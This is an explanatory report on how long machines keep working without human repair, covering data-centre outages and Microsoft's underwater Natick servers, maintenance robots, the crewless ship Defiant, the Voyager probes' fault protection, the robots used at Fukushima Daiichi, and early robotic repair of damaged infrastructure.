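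Evacuating only the site would be much less severe, since the grid would stay up and engineers could still send commands from elsewhere. Cooling would then be the weak point. Suppose the coolant loop has five pumps and needs four, and each pump has the two-year mean time between failures from the earlier example. Without repairs, the loop has only an even chance of lasting nine months. A real cooling plant also has valves, filters, chillers and water treatment, any of which could fail first. If the site can shut down half its racks, it needs less cooling and can probably keep running longer.

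Delta's history supports the view that a site depends more on its shared equipment than on its chips. In 855 days it had eight system-wide outages. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, one from power fluctuations during a tornado, and none from GPU errors. Excluding maintenance, there was an outage every 142 days on average, and engineers had to restart the system each time. They could do much of the restart remotely if nothing had broken.

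### Project Natick

Microsoft has run a data centre that no technician could enter. In 2015 it put a prototype on the seabed off California for 105 days (Fortune, 2020). In June 2018 it lowered a full-scale module, the Northern Isles, to a depth of 117 feet off Orkney, Scotland. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft*, the 40-foot container held 864 servers in 12 racks. Microsoft sealed it, filled it with dry nitrogen and cooled it with seawater through heat exchangers like those in submarines. A cable brought electricity from Orkney's grid, and a station on shore ran the machines.

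Microsoft raised the module in July 2020. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page gives the servers' failure rate as one-eighth of that in a control group on land. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports that eight of the 864 servers failed, while TechRadar puts the total number of servers at 855. By either count, fewer than 1% failed in two years. At eight times that rate, about 7% would have failed on land over the same period.

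The project's leader, Ben Cutler, offered two explanations, according to RIBA Journal: nitrogen corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and nobody was inside to disturb the servers. The steady cold of the sea may also have helped. Because the underwater group differed from the control group in all these ways, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Eight failures is also a small number, so chance alone could easily have halved or nearly doubled it.

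Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that hardware does worse when nobody looks after it. Technicians, or at least the air they need to breathe, apparently cause some of the failures that technicians repair. Cutler said his economic model allowed for some loss of servers over time, and that Natick did considerably better than the model required. An operator who plans for such losses can leave failed servers in the rack and never send anyone in.

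Natick ran for only two years, with ordinary servers, a working power grid and staff on shore. Two years is too short for most parts to wear out, so extrapolating from its failure rate gives the implausible result that half the servers would last for more than 150 years. Racks of AI chips also run far hotter than Natick's servers and have more connections that can fail. Microsoft did not turn the project into a product, and in 2024 it confirmed that it was no longer pursuing underwater data centres.

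### Robots in the aisles

On land, companies have tried to automate technicians' work. The research firm Gartner (2021) listed server upgrades and maintenance among the areas where robots would have the most impact within five years. Near the end of that period, Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (January 2026) still described robots in working data centres as mainly patrolling, sensing and assisting remote staff.

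Meta's trials, which WIRED revealed in August 2026, go further. The company already used self-driving machines to move racks and track inventory. It has also tried using the inventory robot to inspect failures, but tbreak reports that the robot's camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. At Altoona in Iowa, Meta has spent about a year testing a pair of two-armed robots on cable work under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. In Ohio, it is trying a robotic arm, mounted on a scissor lift, that reseats components by pushing them firmly back into their sockets.

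Even plugging in a cable requires a robot to find the right port, insert the connector without damaging it and check that the two machines can communicate, according to Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026). A much simpler device presses the power button on small computers when a person sends a remote command. One employee estimated that automation could replace up to 80% of some workers' workload, but Meta maintains that it needs more workers.

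Data Center Dynamics reports that Google has also tested robots that manage hard drives. Microsoft is developing robots that clean optical fibres and handle cables and optical transceivers, the plug-in units that turn electrical signals into light. Its stated goal is "self-maintaining datacenters". The robots must work among tangles of thin cables that bend when touched and hide whatever is behind them.

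The Japanese company SoftBank has designed a server rack without cables. Robotics and Automation News (2025) describes how each server slides onto metal bars that supply its power, while the connectors for coolant and optical signals join without anyone guiding them. This makes replacing a server easier for a robot, which only has to pull one out and push another in. When SoftBank announced the design, it was still planning to test the rack with robots. The approach works only in buildings that have the new racks.

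No company has reported a data centre in which robots do all the repairs. Such a data centre would still need spare parts. To keep every chip position filled for ten years, it would have to store spares equal to about 90% of its original number of chips at the 9% failure rate, or about 32% at the 3% rate. After that it would need new chips from a factory.

The robots will break too, and accounts of Meta's trials do not identify who repairs them. Presumably technicians or the manufacturers do, since none of the machines on trial is assigned to fix another robot. Workers already complain about how long the robots spend charging. Suppose a site has ten robots that each run for an average of one year before failing. Without repairs, half would have failed after about eight months, and the last would fail after about three years on average. At the 9% rate, a GPU lasts eleven years on average,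 so the robots would fail long before most of the chips they maintained, unless they could also repair one another.

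## Machines built to run without repair: the ship Defiant and the Voyager probes

Microsoft expected some of the servers it sealed under the sea to fail, and planned to leave them in the rack. The American ship USX-1 Defiant and NASA's two Voyager space probes apply the same idea to machines that also have to steer and stay in contact. Defiant's designers assumed that no mechanic would come aboard for up to a year, and Voyager's assumed that none ever would. The ship and the probes still need human operators, who direct them by radio.

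### A ship with no room for a crew

On an ordinary ship, the crew checks the engines, clears filters and fixes leaks during the voyage. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS) to find out what a ship could be like without a crew. Naval Technology reports that in October 2020 DARPA awarded seven contracts for ship designs and supporting technology, including software that monitors the machinery and adapts to faults. The contractor Serco led the design of Defiant, and a shipyard in Washington State finished building it in February 2025.

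Defiant is 55 metres long, weighs 240 tonnes and can carry 60 tonnes of payload. *No crew required* (Diamond, 2025) reports that the ship has no bridge, galley or berths and that Serco chose commercial components to make it easy to build. In DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, programme manager Greg Avicola says the hull is only as wide as its largest piece of hardware requires, because nobody needs a passageway. Small yards that normally look after yachts, tugs and workboats can build and maintain such a simple hull.

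Defiant gets repairs only in port. At sea it has to keep running when parts break, and DARPA calls reliability without a crew "the new hardest problem". The main solution is redundancy. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026) describes a planned power system of four 200 kW generators, which the builder can spread around the ship. If one fails, 600 kW remain, whereas a ship with a single 800 kW generator would lose all power.

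A ship running on fewer generators loses proportionally less speed than power. As a rule of thumb, the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a ship that loses half its propulsion power can still reach about 80% of its former speed. On a patrol that lasts months, arriving a little late is usually acceptable.

### Refuelling with nobody on deck

Defiant's range is 7,000 nautical miles. On its first ocean passage it covered about 220 nautical miles a day, and at that pace a full tank lasts 32 days. A year of steady sailing would take about eleven refuellings, and the one-year goal depends on doing them at sea.

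During refuelling at sea, sailors on the receiving ship normally catch the lines and connect the hose. DARPA's *Automated Fueling-At-Sea Test Completed for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Program* (2024) reports a test with two older experimental ships, Mariner and Ranger. Ranger carried a receiving station like the one planned for Defiant. Mariner passed across a fuelling probe, which connected while the people aboard Ranger only watched. In September 2025, the team repeated the exercise with Defiant itself near Port Hueneme, California. Nobody was aboard Defiant when the line went across, the probe connected and water, used instead of fuel, flowed into the ship.

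The supply ship, however, had a crew. DARPA kept the refueling procedure close to the standard one so that tanker crews would have little to learn. The tests therefore removed the need for people on only one of the two ships, and Defiant still relies on a crewed tanker, a fuel depot and a refinery.

### Five days out of 365

Defiant left Port Angeles in Washington State in early September 2025 and reached Port Hueneme on 8 September, after sailing more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It spent about a week there practising docking, high-speed turns and refuelling. It then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and returned to Long Beach at the end of the month. DARPA does not say how long that trip took, but the dates imply two weeks at most.

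Over the winter, engineers in Long Beach made several changes to improve the ship's reliability. Defiant was back on the water in February 2026. By 27 March, when DARPA published *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026), the ship was testing new navigation software off Long Beach and undergoing final acceptance trials of its machinery controls.

Defiant will also get a new power management system from Arc, a company that makes electric boats. Seapower Magazine published Arc's press release, *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), in November 2026. In it, Arc promises that the system will detect and resolve electrical faults by itself, presumably by cutting off the faulty section and rerouting power around it. Operators will also be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that once required a technician. The release puts Defiant's time at sea at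 up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's goal. The figure comes from a supplier, so it doesn't prove that DARPA has lowered its target.

The longest voyage with a published duration is thus five days, or 1.4% of a year. Even two weeks would be only 4%. The trials have so far been a better test of navigation, docking and refuelling than of a year without repairs. Suppose Defiant suffered a fault that stopped it every 50 days on average. It would have a 90% chance of completing a five-day trip, but less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a year. For an even chance of lasting a year, it would need to average about 17 months between such faults.

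### How Voyager responds to faults

NASA launched Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 in 1977. According to Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*, which relays a CNN report, engineers built them to last five years and explore Jupiter and Saturn. Both have left the region of space that the Sun's particles and magnetic field dominate. They cannot return for repair, so their only spare parts are those they carried at launch.

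Radio signals take so long to reach the Voyager probes that people on Earth cannot respond to a sudden fault in time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, therefore relies on fault protection, a set of automatic responses stored on board. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) gives the thrusters, the small rockets that keep the antenna pointing at Earth, as an example. The computers switch to the backup thrusters if they detect a problem with the active ones.

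Fault protection can also put a spacecraft into safe mode, in which it carries out only essential operations, according to JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data*. These usually include staying warm, holding its orientation and listening for commands. Safe mode prevents further damage while engineers look for the cause, but it does not repair the fault. If nobody contacts the spacecraft again, it may stay in safe mode until its power runs out.

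Engineers cannot fix a spacecraft's broken receiver by sending it a command. Spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the software treats the receiver as failed and may switch to spare radio equipment, enter a safe state, or do both. The Voyager team sends commands weekly, according to NASA, so the countdown normally keeps restarting.

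The mission plan, *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, also covers the case where the spare equipment does not help. The probe carries a Backup Mission Load, a stored sequence of instructions that keeps it operating if it can no longer receive commands. Engineers wrote it for a broken receiver, but it would work equally well if nobody were left to send commands. Voyager is the only machine described so far with a stored plan for continuing without its operators.

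### Fewer spares and less power every year

Defiant and the Voyager probes keep running longer by switching to spares and giving up functions. They cannot replace parts while they are away, so each switch leaves fewer options for the next fault. The Voyager probes have operated this way for decades.

In 2004, two heaters failed in the thrusters that control Voyager 1's roll, its rotation about the axis that points towards Earth. Live Science's *'Yet another miracle save'* reports that the team accepted the loss because the backup thrusters worked well. Twenty years later, propellant residue was clogging the backups. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025), engineers revived the original thrusters. They had to do it before the antenna on Earth that sends commands to the probe went offline for upgrades.

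Old spares are risky too. JPL's *Record Set for Most Distant Spacecraft Maintenance* describes an earlier switch to backup attitude-control equipment that nobody had tested since 1980. The failing component's backup worked only with the backup Sun sensor and star tracker, so engineers had to change all three at once. If any of the backups had malfunctioned, the antenna could have turned away from Earth, and the team could have lost contact.

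The power supply has no backup. Each probe runs on generators that turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, and loses about 4 watts of power a year. To compensate, engineers have been switching off equipment. Voyager 1 launched with ten science instruments and has two still running, while Voyager 2 has three, according to Jagran Josh's *Voyager 1 Stops Sending Science Data*.

Engineers have to choose carefully what to switch off, because the equipment also helps to heat the spacecraft. In September 2026, in a step they nicknamed the "Big Bang", they turned off three devices on Voyager 1 and turned on three others that use less power. They had to make all the swaps at once to keep the heat properly distributed. Otherwise, they would have had to switch off another instrument as early as summer 2027.

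Voyager also has an automatic safeguard for power shortages, but its operators try to avoid triggering it. Space Daily's *The complete story of Voyager's interstellar mission* reports that Voyager 1's power dropped unexpectedly during a manoeuvre in February 2026, and the team chose an instrument to turn off before the safeguard could start shutting equipment down. The article contrasts a shutdown by engineers who know the mission's priorities with one that follows simple voltage thresholds. An automatic shutdown can turn off something the mission needs, even if it protects the power supply.

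### Fixing a memory chip from 24 billion kilometres away

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data, though its radio signal still arrived. NASA traced the problem to one of three onboard computers, the flight data subsystem, which packages scientific and engineering data for transmission.

Engineers first tried restarting Voyager 1's computer, but it didn't help. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* gives two reasons why progress was then slow. Each command took 22.5 hours to reach the probe. Before sending a new one, engineers often had to work out what it would do from decades-old documents, written by people who had not foreseen such faults.

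The team then sent a "poke", a command to make the computer try different sequences in its software, in case one of them avoided the damaged section. The response arrived on 3 March 2024. Engineers began decoding it on 7 March and found three days later that it contained a readout of the computer's memory (*NASA finds clue while solving Voyager 1's communication breakdown case*). This let them look for the damage directly.

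A single failed chip on Voyager 1 made about 3% of the computer's memory unusable, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers stopped using it. No single part of the remaining memory had room for all the displaced code, so they split it into sections, stored them in different places and adjusted them to work together. Readable data reached Earth on 20 April, and the probe resumed normal science operations in June.

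The repair took a little over five months to produce the first readable data. A signal's round trip took 45 hours, so there was time for more than 80 exchanges. The distance made every test slow, but most of the delay probably came from working out what had failed and what to send.

GPU memory does a small part of this job automatically, using spare rows. Voyager's fault protection had no comparable response to a lost memory chip, so engineers had to invent one. The probe therefore depends on a small group of people who understand computers from the 1970s. In Gizmodo's *Keeping Voyager Alive*, project scientist Linda Spilker says most engineers left after the visit to Neptune, when NASA expected the probes to last only a few more years.

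Written knowledge has been disappearing as well. Hackaday's *The Computers of Voyager* (2024) describes asking JPL for a technical paper on the onboard computers. JPL had no copy in its archives, and the engineers on the Voyager team had never heard of the paper.

### Voyager in late 2026

Voyager 1 had two more communication failures in autumn 2026. On 18 and 19 October, NASA's antennas could not detect its signal. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to investigate. JPL found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had turned on, a recovery that needed no human help. Engineers had not yet established whether this explained the loss of signal.

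On 14 November, exactly three years after the memory fault appeared, the data stopped again. The carrier signal, the radio wave that carries the data, kept arriving. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* explains that this suggests the transmitter and attitude-control computer are working, since the antenna must still be facing Earth. The flight data subsystem is again the suspected cause.

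Four days later, Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day, about 25.9 billion kilometres. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the response takes another 24. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NASA was still diagnosing the fault on 27 November and that the work could take months.

### If the ground teams disappeared

Voyager has spent 49 years in space with help from engineers, who have intervened repeatedly in the last three years alone. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about what would probably have happened to Voyager 1 without them. The entry for October 2024 draws on Gulf Times' *Voyager’s resilience*.

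| Event | Response | Probable result without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chip fails, November 2023 | Engineers move the code | No readable data from then on |
| Fault protection triggers, October 2024 | Probe uses a fainter transmitter, and engineers find its signal | Probe keeps transmitting faintly |
| Backup thrusters clog, by 2025 | Engineers revive the original thrusters | Antenna eventually drifts away from Earth |
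| Power drops, February 2026 | Engineers switch off an instrument in April | Automatic safeguard may cut equipment |
| Thrusters go offline, October 2026 | Fault protection turns on the backups | The same, if the backups still work |

If the team disappeared now, the probes would barely change at first. Voyager 1 would go on transmitting an empty signal, and Voyager 2 measurements. After a while without commands, the command-loss timers would run out, and the software would respond as if a receiver had broken. This would achieve nothing, because the receivers would be fine. The Backup Mission Load could then keep the probes working.

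Power would probably become the limit within a few years. NASA expects the September savings to keep the current instruments running until at least summer 2027. After that, with nobody to choose what to switch off, the automatic safeguard would have to shut things off. A probe might lose a science instrument and carry on, or lose a heater, and cold could then disable the thrusters. Contact would end once the antenna no longer pointed at Earth, even if some electronics still worked. The probes would keep coasting indefinitely, since that takes no power.

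Defiant would probably stop much sooner. Its software could still steer and avoid other ships, and what it did next would depend on the instructions its team had loaded. At the pace of its first ocean passage, its fuel would last about a month. At half that speed, the engines would need only about an eighth of the power, so the same fuel could in theory last eight months, though the true figure would be lower because the computers and sensors also use power. No tanker would come to refuel it at sea. Defiant might manage to dock by itself, as it did several times at Port Hueneme, but nobody would be there to refuel it or change a filter. If it ran out of fuel at sea, it would drift until it sank or ran aground.

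A machinery fault could easily stop the ship before the fuel ran out, and five-day voyages give no reliable estimate of when. Voyager's environment is easier in this respect because it has no salt water, waves or traffic, and Voyager has no engine that must run all day.

### When one spacecraft services another

Other spacecraft have kept some satellites near Earth running. In February 2020, Mission Extension Vehicle-1, a spacecraft from the American company Northrop Grumman, docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running out of fuel. The satellite was not built for docking, so the vehicle gripped its engine nozzle. The vehicle's thrusters then steered both spacecraft, and the satellite worked for about five more years.

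The vehicle extended the satellite's life, which no other machine can currently do for Defiant or Voyager. It arrived nineteen years after the satellite's launch and took over one function, as a spare thruster would have, but it did not refuel the satellite or replace any of its parts. Ground teams planned and supervised the docking.

The method also works only where a servicing vehicle can go. A craft that left Earth today at twice Voyager 1's speed would need about 48 years to catch up with it. Distances near Earth are manageable, but a servicing vehicle has limited fuel and parts that can fail. Someone would have to keep building and launching new ones to maintain a fleet of satellites indefinitely.

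## Robots in the wrecked reactors at Fukushima Daiichi

Since 2011, robots have had to go into damaged buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan to cut, grip and carry things that people can't get near. It is the longest real test of robots in this kind of work. Defiant and the Voyager probes, by contrast, keep going by switching to spares and never attempt a physical repair. Fukushima Daiichi will never generate power again, so the robots' work there isn't strictly recovery, but dismantling a wrecked machine takes many of the same skills as repairing one.

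### What the robots face

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Without power the cooling stopped, and the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Much of it burned through the steel pressure vessels, mixed with metal and concrete, and hardened at the bottom of the containment vessels, the larger shells around them. AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) puts the amount of this "fuel debris" and other hazardous material at around 880 tonnes.

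Radiation limits how long people can work at the wrecked reactors. TEPCO (2026), the plant's owner, reports readings in and around the Unit 2 reactor from about 4 millisieverts (mSv) an hour on the second floor to between 15 and 70 grays (Gy) an hour at the worst points. Japanese law normally allows a radiation worker 50 mSv in a year. A worker would reach that limit in about twelve and a half hours on the second floor, and in six minutes at a point where TEPCO measured 500 mSv an hour. A dose of about 5 Gy kills most people who get no treatment, and a person exposed to 70 Gy an hour would receive that dose in a little over four minutes.

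Electronics tolerate far more radiation than people do, but the damage adds up. Radiation traps charge in chips and darkens lens glass. A camera that can take a total of 1,000 Gy would last about six days at 7 Gy an hour and about 14 hours at 70 Gy an hour.

### From tracked robots to drones

The first robots in the reactor buildings were PackBots, which the American company iRobot had developed for soldiers. In April 2011, operators steered them around the ground floors by remote control. The PackBots opened doors, took pictures and measured radiation, which helped TEPCO work out where people could go. In Unit 2, steam fogged the camera and cut the survey short.

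Quince, a tracked robot from Japanese universities, could climb stairs. Thick concrete stops radio signals, so its operators controlled it through a cable that unwound behind it. It surveyed upper floors from June 2011 until October, when the cable snagged and broke in Unit 2. TEPCO left the robot on the third floor.

Getting inside the containment vessels took longer, partly because the robots had to fit through narrow pipes. In April 2015, operators sent a cabled crawler into Unit 1 to film the interior and measure radiation. It could straighten out to pass through a pipe and then change shape to drive. It jammed after about ten metres, and TEPCO cut its cable.

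In February 2017, TEPCO sent two remotely controlled robots along a rail into Unit 2. The first was clearing the rail with water jets when radiation began to darken its camera picture, and operators pulled it out after about two hours. A week later, TEPCO sent in Scorpion, named after the camera on its tail, to look under the reactor. It got stuck in material still on the rail, and TEPCO abandoned it.

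Because the vessel of Unit 3 was flooded, operators used a swimming robot called Little Sunfish, a cabled vehicle about 30 cm long. In July 2017, they steered it using its camera and took the first pictures of what was very probably melted fuel. In Unit 2, TEPCO gave up on vehicles and instead lowered instruments from a long pipe. In 2019, a two-fingered gripper on this pipe lifted pebble-sized pieces of debris but could not move other lumps. Underwater vehicles later showed that some of the concrete supporting the reactor in Unit 1 had worn away, exposing the steel bars inside.

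TEPCO now also uses drones. The only usable opening into Unit 3's primary containment vessel (PCV) is about 140 mm wide, according to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026). In March 2026, drones small enough to fit through the opening filmed a hole in the pressure vessel and probable fuel debris, as Associated Press' *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026) reports. A wireless drone has no cable to snag, but its battery lasts only minutes.

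### Nine-tenths of a gram

Removing debris is much harder than looking at it. TEPCO planned to start in 2021 with a remotely controlled arm, but the arm was late, and the company switched to a simpler device that worked like a fishing rod, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本福岛核电站燃料碎片取出作业推迟 报废前景不明*. The Star's *A robot will soon try to remove melted nuclear fuel* (2024) describes a demonstration in which tongs came down from the end of a telescopic pipe and picked up a piece of gravel. In the real attempt, in Unit 2, TEPCO aimed to remove less than 3 grams of debris.

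Workers had to push the device into the reactor by hand, using a series of connected pipes. On the first day, 22 August 2024, they found that they had lined up the pipes in the wrong order, and TEPCO called off the attempt. Nobody from TEPCO had been there to check. Work resumed on 10 September but stopped again a week later because two cameras on the device had failed, Nuclear Engineering International reports. TEPCO suspected that radiation had caused charge to build up in their circuits. It withdrew the device, and workers replaced the cameras. TEPCO obtained its sample, which weighed about 0.7 grams, on 7 November.

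Before the next attempt, TEPCO fitted a new camera, made the tip more stable and gave the workers intensive training, according to The Independent. In April 2025 the device collected another 0.2 grams from a spot one or two metres closer to the centre. The job took eight days instead of eleven weeks. The basic machine was the same, so preparation and a camera that kept working probably account for most of the time saved.

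The two samples make up about a billionth of the debris. TEPCO wanted them for laboratory analysis, to help engineers design larger tools, so their size doesn't show how fast robots could clear the reactor.

### The 22-metre arm

The arm that should have started work in 2021 entered Unit 2 in October 2026. It is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and moves on 18 axes, according to its developer, the research institute IRID (2026). IRID adapted British technology for remotely maintaining fusion reactors, began building the arm in Britain in 2018 and shipped it to Japan in 2021. Nearly five years of tests and alterations followed. Before the arm had done any work in the reactor, engineers at a full-size mock-up found parts that had deteriorated with age and replaced these and similar ones, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (February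 2026).

The cameras caused a further delay. Tests could not confirm the manufacturer's specified radiation resistance, and TEPCO could not buy spares, so it switched to another type. METI, Japan's industry ministry, gave this switch as a reason for moving the start to the 2026 fiscal year. The new cameras perform as specified, but they can't survive the radiation dose planned for the whole job.

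TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (July 2026) describes how operators maintain the arm remotely. The arm sits in a sealed metal box bolted to the reactor's opening, together with a smaller two-armed robot. From a distant control room, operators use the smaller robot to change the big arm's cameras and tools. If every camera fails at once, they can still withdraw the arm using its control program and a virtual model of the surroundings, a method they have tested.

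A site without people would need robots to service other robots, but at Fukushima this is limited to a few planned jobs. If a motor at the arm's tip fails inside the reactor, TEPCO plans to cut off the tip, recover the rest of the arm and end the investigation. If the two-armed robot's motor fails, TEPCO will consider replacing the whole robot, which it expects to take a long time.

In July 2026, with the arm already in its box at the reactor, the brake on one joint would not release. A permanent magnet holds the brake shut, and an electromagnet is supposed to release it by cancelling the magnet's pull. Engineers confirmed that the command went out, the cables were intact and power arrived. Raising the voltage and then vibrating the motor did not release the brake. By elimination, they attributed the fault to a mechanical part they could not inspect, and concluded that the motor needed replacing.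 They had already replaced the motor once during maintenance, and the new one had passed its tests.

TEPCO opened the valve to the reactor at 10 am on 2 October, after four postponements according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). Operators moved the arm in by 1.2 metres and washed away deposits with high-pressure water. They closed the valve again soon after 1 pm, according to Jiji Press' *福島第１原発２号機を調査*. Clearing obstacles and surveying will take three to four months. The arm will collect debris only after that, probably in early 2027, and will again take just a few grams.

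TEPCO had hoped to begin full-scale removal of the debris in the early 2030s, but it no longer expects to start, at Unit 3, before the 2037 fiscal year. *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that the government and TEPCO still aim to finish decommissioning the plant by 2051. To remove 880 tonnes between April 2037 and the end of 2051, robots would have to bring out about 160 kg every day. Going from grams to that rate looks very optimistic, and nobody has yet decided where the debris will go.

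### Why the work is slow

Hardware problems have caused much of the delay. Radiation wears out cameras, cables snag, and the big arm has only 10 to 20 mm of clearance through the opening. Elsewhere on the site, an underwater robot has been gathering radioactive material from a flooded basement. METI reports that TEPCO was replacing it because its total radiation dose was close to the limit. Robots are consumables in this job, so it depends on a supply of new ones.

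Robots at Fukushima also make few decisions. The big arm follows movement programs that engineers wrote and checked on the mock-up, while an operator supervises with a mouse. The two-armed robot is fully manual. Work with the big arm is slow wherever the wreckage differs from the mock-up, because people have to survey the area, update the virtual model and plan each movement before the arm goes in.

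Safety rules slow the work further. Any device that enters the reactor has to pass through a sealed barrier so that no contamination escapes. If it brings out a sample, workers have to measure the sample's radiation, handle it in a sealed glovebox and pack it in several containers, even if it weighs less than a gram. Some of this caution would make sense even without the rules, because an arm that jammed in the opening could block the best way into the reactor for years.

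Removing the fuel from Unit 2's storage pool would take almost as long with a crane that worked twice as fast. The fuel there is intact, and operators have been lifting it out with a remotely controlled crane since June 2026, after practising on dummy fuel. Each assembly, or bundle of fuel rods, takes less than an hour, according to Jiji Press' *２号機燃料取り出し「順調」*. By 19 October, operators had removed 126 of the 615 assemblies. Handling therefore took at most 126 hours in 139 days, or about 4% of the time. Work has stopped until spring 2027 for inspections and to make space in the pool that receives the fuel.

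### What better AI could change

AI could help most with planning and control. A program that recognised obstacles and chose a safe path could save days of surveying and rehearsal at each new spot. A simple check of camera images might have caught the pipes that were in the wrong order in 2024. AI could also speed up fault-finding and the design of new tools, which might save more time across a decade of preparation than better driving would.

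More capable AI would not free a jammed brake or make a camera survive 70 Gy an hour. It would not necessarily remove the cable either, because the chips that run capable AI models are also vulnerable to radiation and would probably have to stay outside, communicating with the robot by cable or radio. Almost all of the big arm's five-year delay came before it entered the reactor, when its ability to navigate the wreckage hardly mattered.

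The effect on safety rules is harder to predict. Better maps and predictions would reduce the uncertainty that makes people cautious. But TEPCO justifies its movement programs by saying that engineers have verified them and can reproduce the results. A robot that improvised would lack that justification until regulators could test its judgement.

김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei that the Japanese government and TEPCO will set up a consortium on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, to help decommission the plant. The robots under consideration include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. This is still a plan, so it doesn't show that such robots can do the work.

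### Is Fukushima too extreme a case?

The slow progress at Fukushima is poor evidence about how fast robots could replace a broken server or pump elsewhere. Most broken machines stand in places where a technician could work safely. A robot in a data centre can use ordinary cameras and a radio link, and its owner can repair it on the spot. Even at Fukushima, remote handling in the fuel pool goes quickly despite high radiation, because the objects there are intact and the operators know their shape.

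Radiation caused only some of the failures. Quince, the crawler in Unit 1 and Scorpion all got stuck. Workers mixed up the pipes, and the arm's brake jammed before the arm entered the reactor. All of this could happen in an ordinary factory, but there somebody could walk over and free the robot. If people were gone, nobody could do that at any site, just as nobody could at Fukushima.

The comparison can also understate what robots could do. TEPCO had only one 22-metre arm and could not risk losing it. An industry that mass-produced robots could send in ten cheap ones and accept the loss of nine, as long as the wrecks didn't block the way. But robots in an abandoned world would lack the support that Fukushima's robots had from thousands of workers, full-size mock-ups and a government determined to finish the job.

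### If the staff left

The arm would stop at once, since it moves only under an operator's supervision. Water would be the more urgent problem. Rain and groundwater still seep into the damaged buildings at about 60 cubic metres a day, down from 540 in 2014, according to 廃炉・汚染水・処理水対策チーム's *廃炉・汚染水・処理水対策の概要* (2026). Pumps remove this water for treatment and keep the level inside below the groundwater outside, so that leaks flow inwards.

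The debris now gives off so little heat that TEPCO has stopped the cooling water for days at a time in tests without serious warming. A second meltdown is therefore unlikely. But once the pumps lost power or broke down, none of the robots at the site could restart them. The contaminated water would rise over weeks or months, and some could leak into the ground and the sea.

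## Robots and drones that rebuild damaged structures

Robots are dismantling the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which will never run again. After most disasters, though, people want the damaged equipment back in service, which requires rebuilding as well as clearing debris. Researchers and companies have automated parts of this work, but usually only one task at a time.

Suppose a storm hits a substation in the hills. A landslide buries part of the only access road and carries away 20 metres of the stone wall supporting it. At the substation, branches break several insulators (the ceramic or glass parts that keep live wires away from their metal supports), a line comes down, and flying debris punctures a transformer. To restore the supply, somebody has to survey the damage, clear the road, design the repair, obtain materials, rebuild the wall, reconnect the lines and test everything before switching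 on. Any robots that help will also need maintenance.

### Finding the damage

Machines already do a large part of the surveying. Utilities fly drones over damaged lines to get pictures quickly, even when trees block the roads. Many substations also have patrol robots that drive set routes, take thermal images and read gauges. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 industry count of more than 1,000 outdoor patrol robots in full operation worldwide. Robots that physically act on the equipment are much less common.

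Some machines take measurements that once required a climb. The state newspaper China Daily describes a robot that tests the insulators on transmission towers. A technician needs more than an hour to climb a 220 kV tower and test each insulator disc by hand. The robot cuts that time by nearly half. It moves along the string of insulators by itself, measures their electrical resistance and sends the readings to an operator.

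People still have to interpret the readings to plan the repair. A drone photo can show a hole in a transformer's casing, but not whether water has reached the windings inside or whether the ground under the foundation has moved. Crews normally take oil samples and run electrical tests to find out, and an engineer then decides whether the transformer can stay.

### Clearing the road

Japanese contractors have moved earth with unoccupied machines since the 1990s, when operators steered excavators and bulldozers by remote control below the volcano Mount Unzen. More recently, the builder Kajima has used self-driving bulldozers, dump trucks and rollers at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, with a few people supervising from a control room. Those machines repeat planned movements on a prepared site, whereas a landslide is less orderly and its soil may hide tree trunks, rocks and pieces of the road.

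*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to dig out buried obstacles with an excavator. The excavator's bucket cannot grasp a buried object, so it has to scrape the soil away in several passes. Before each pass, a camera measures the shape of the ground and the software marks the obstacle. The program then chooses the position, depth and length of the next cut.

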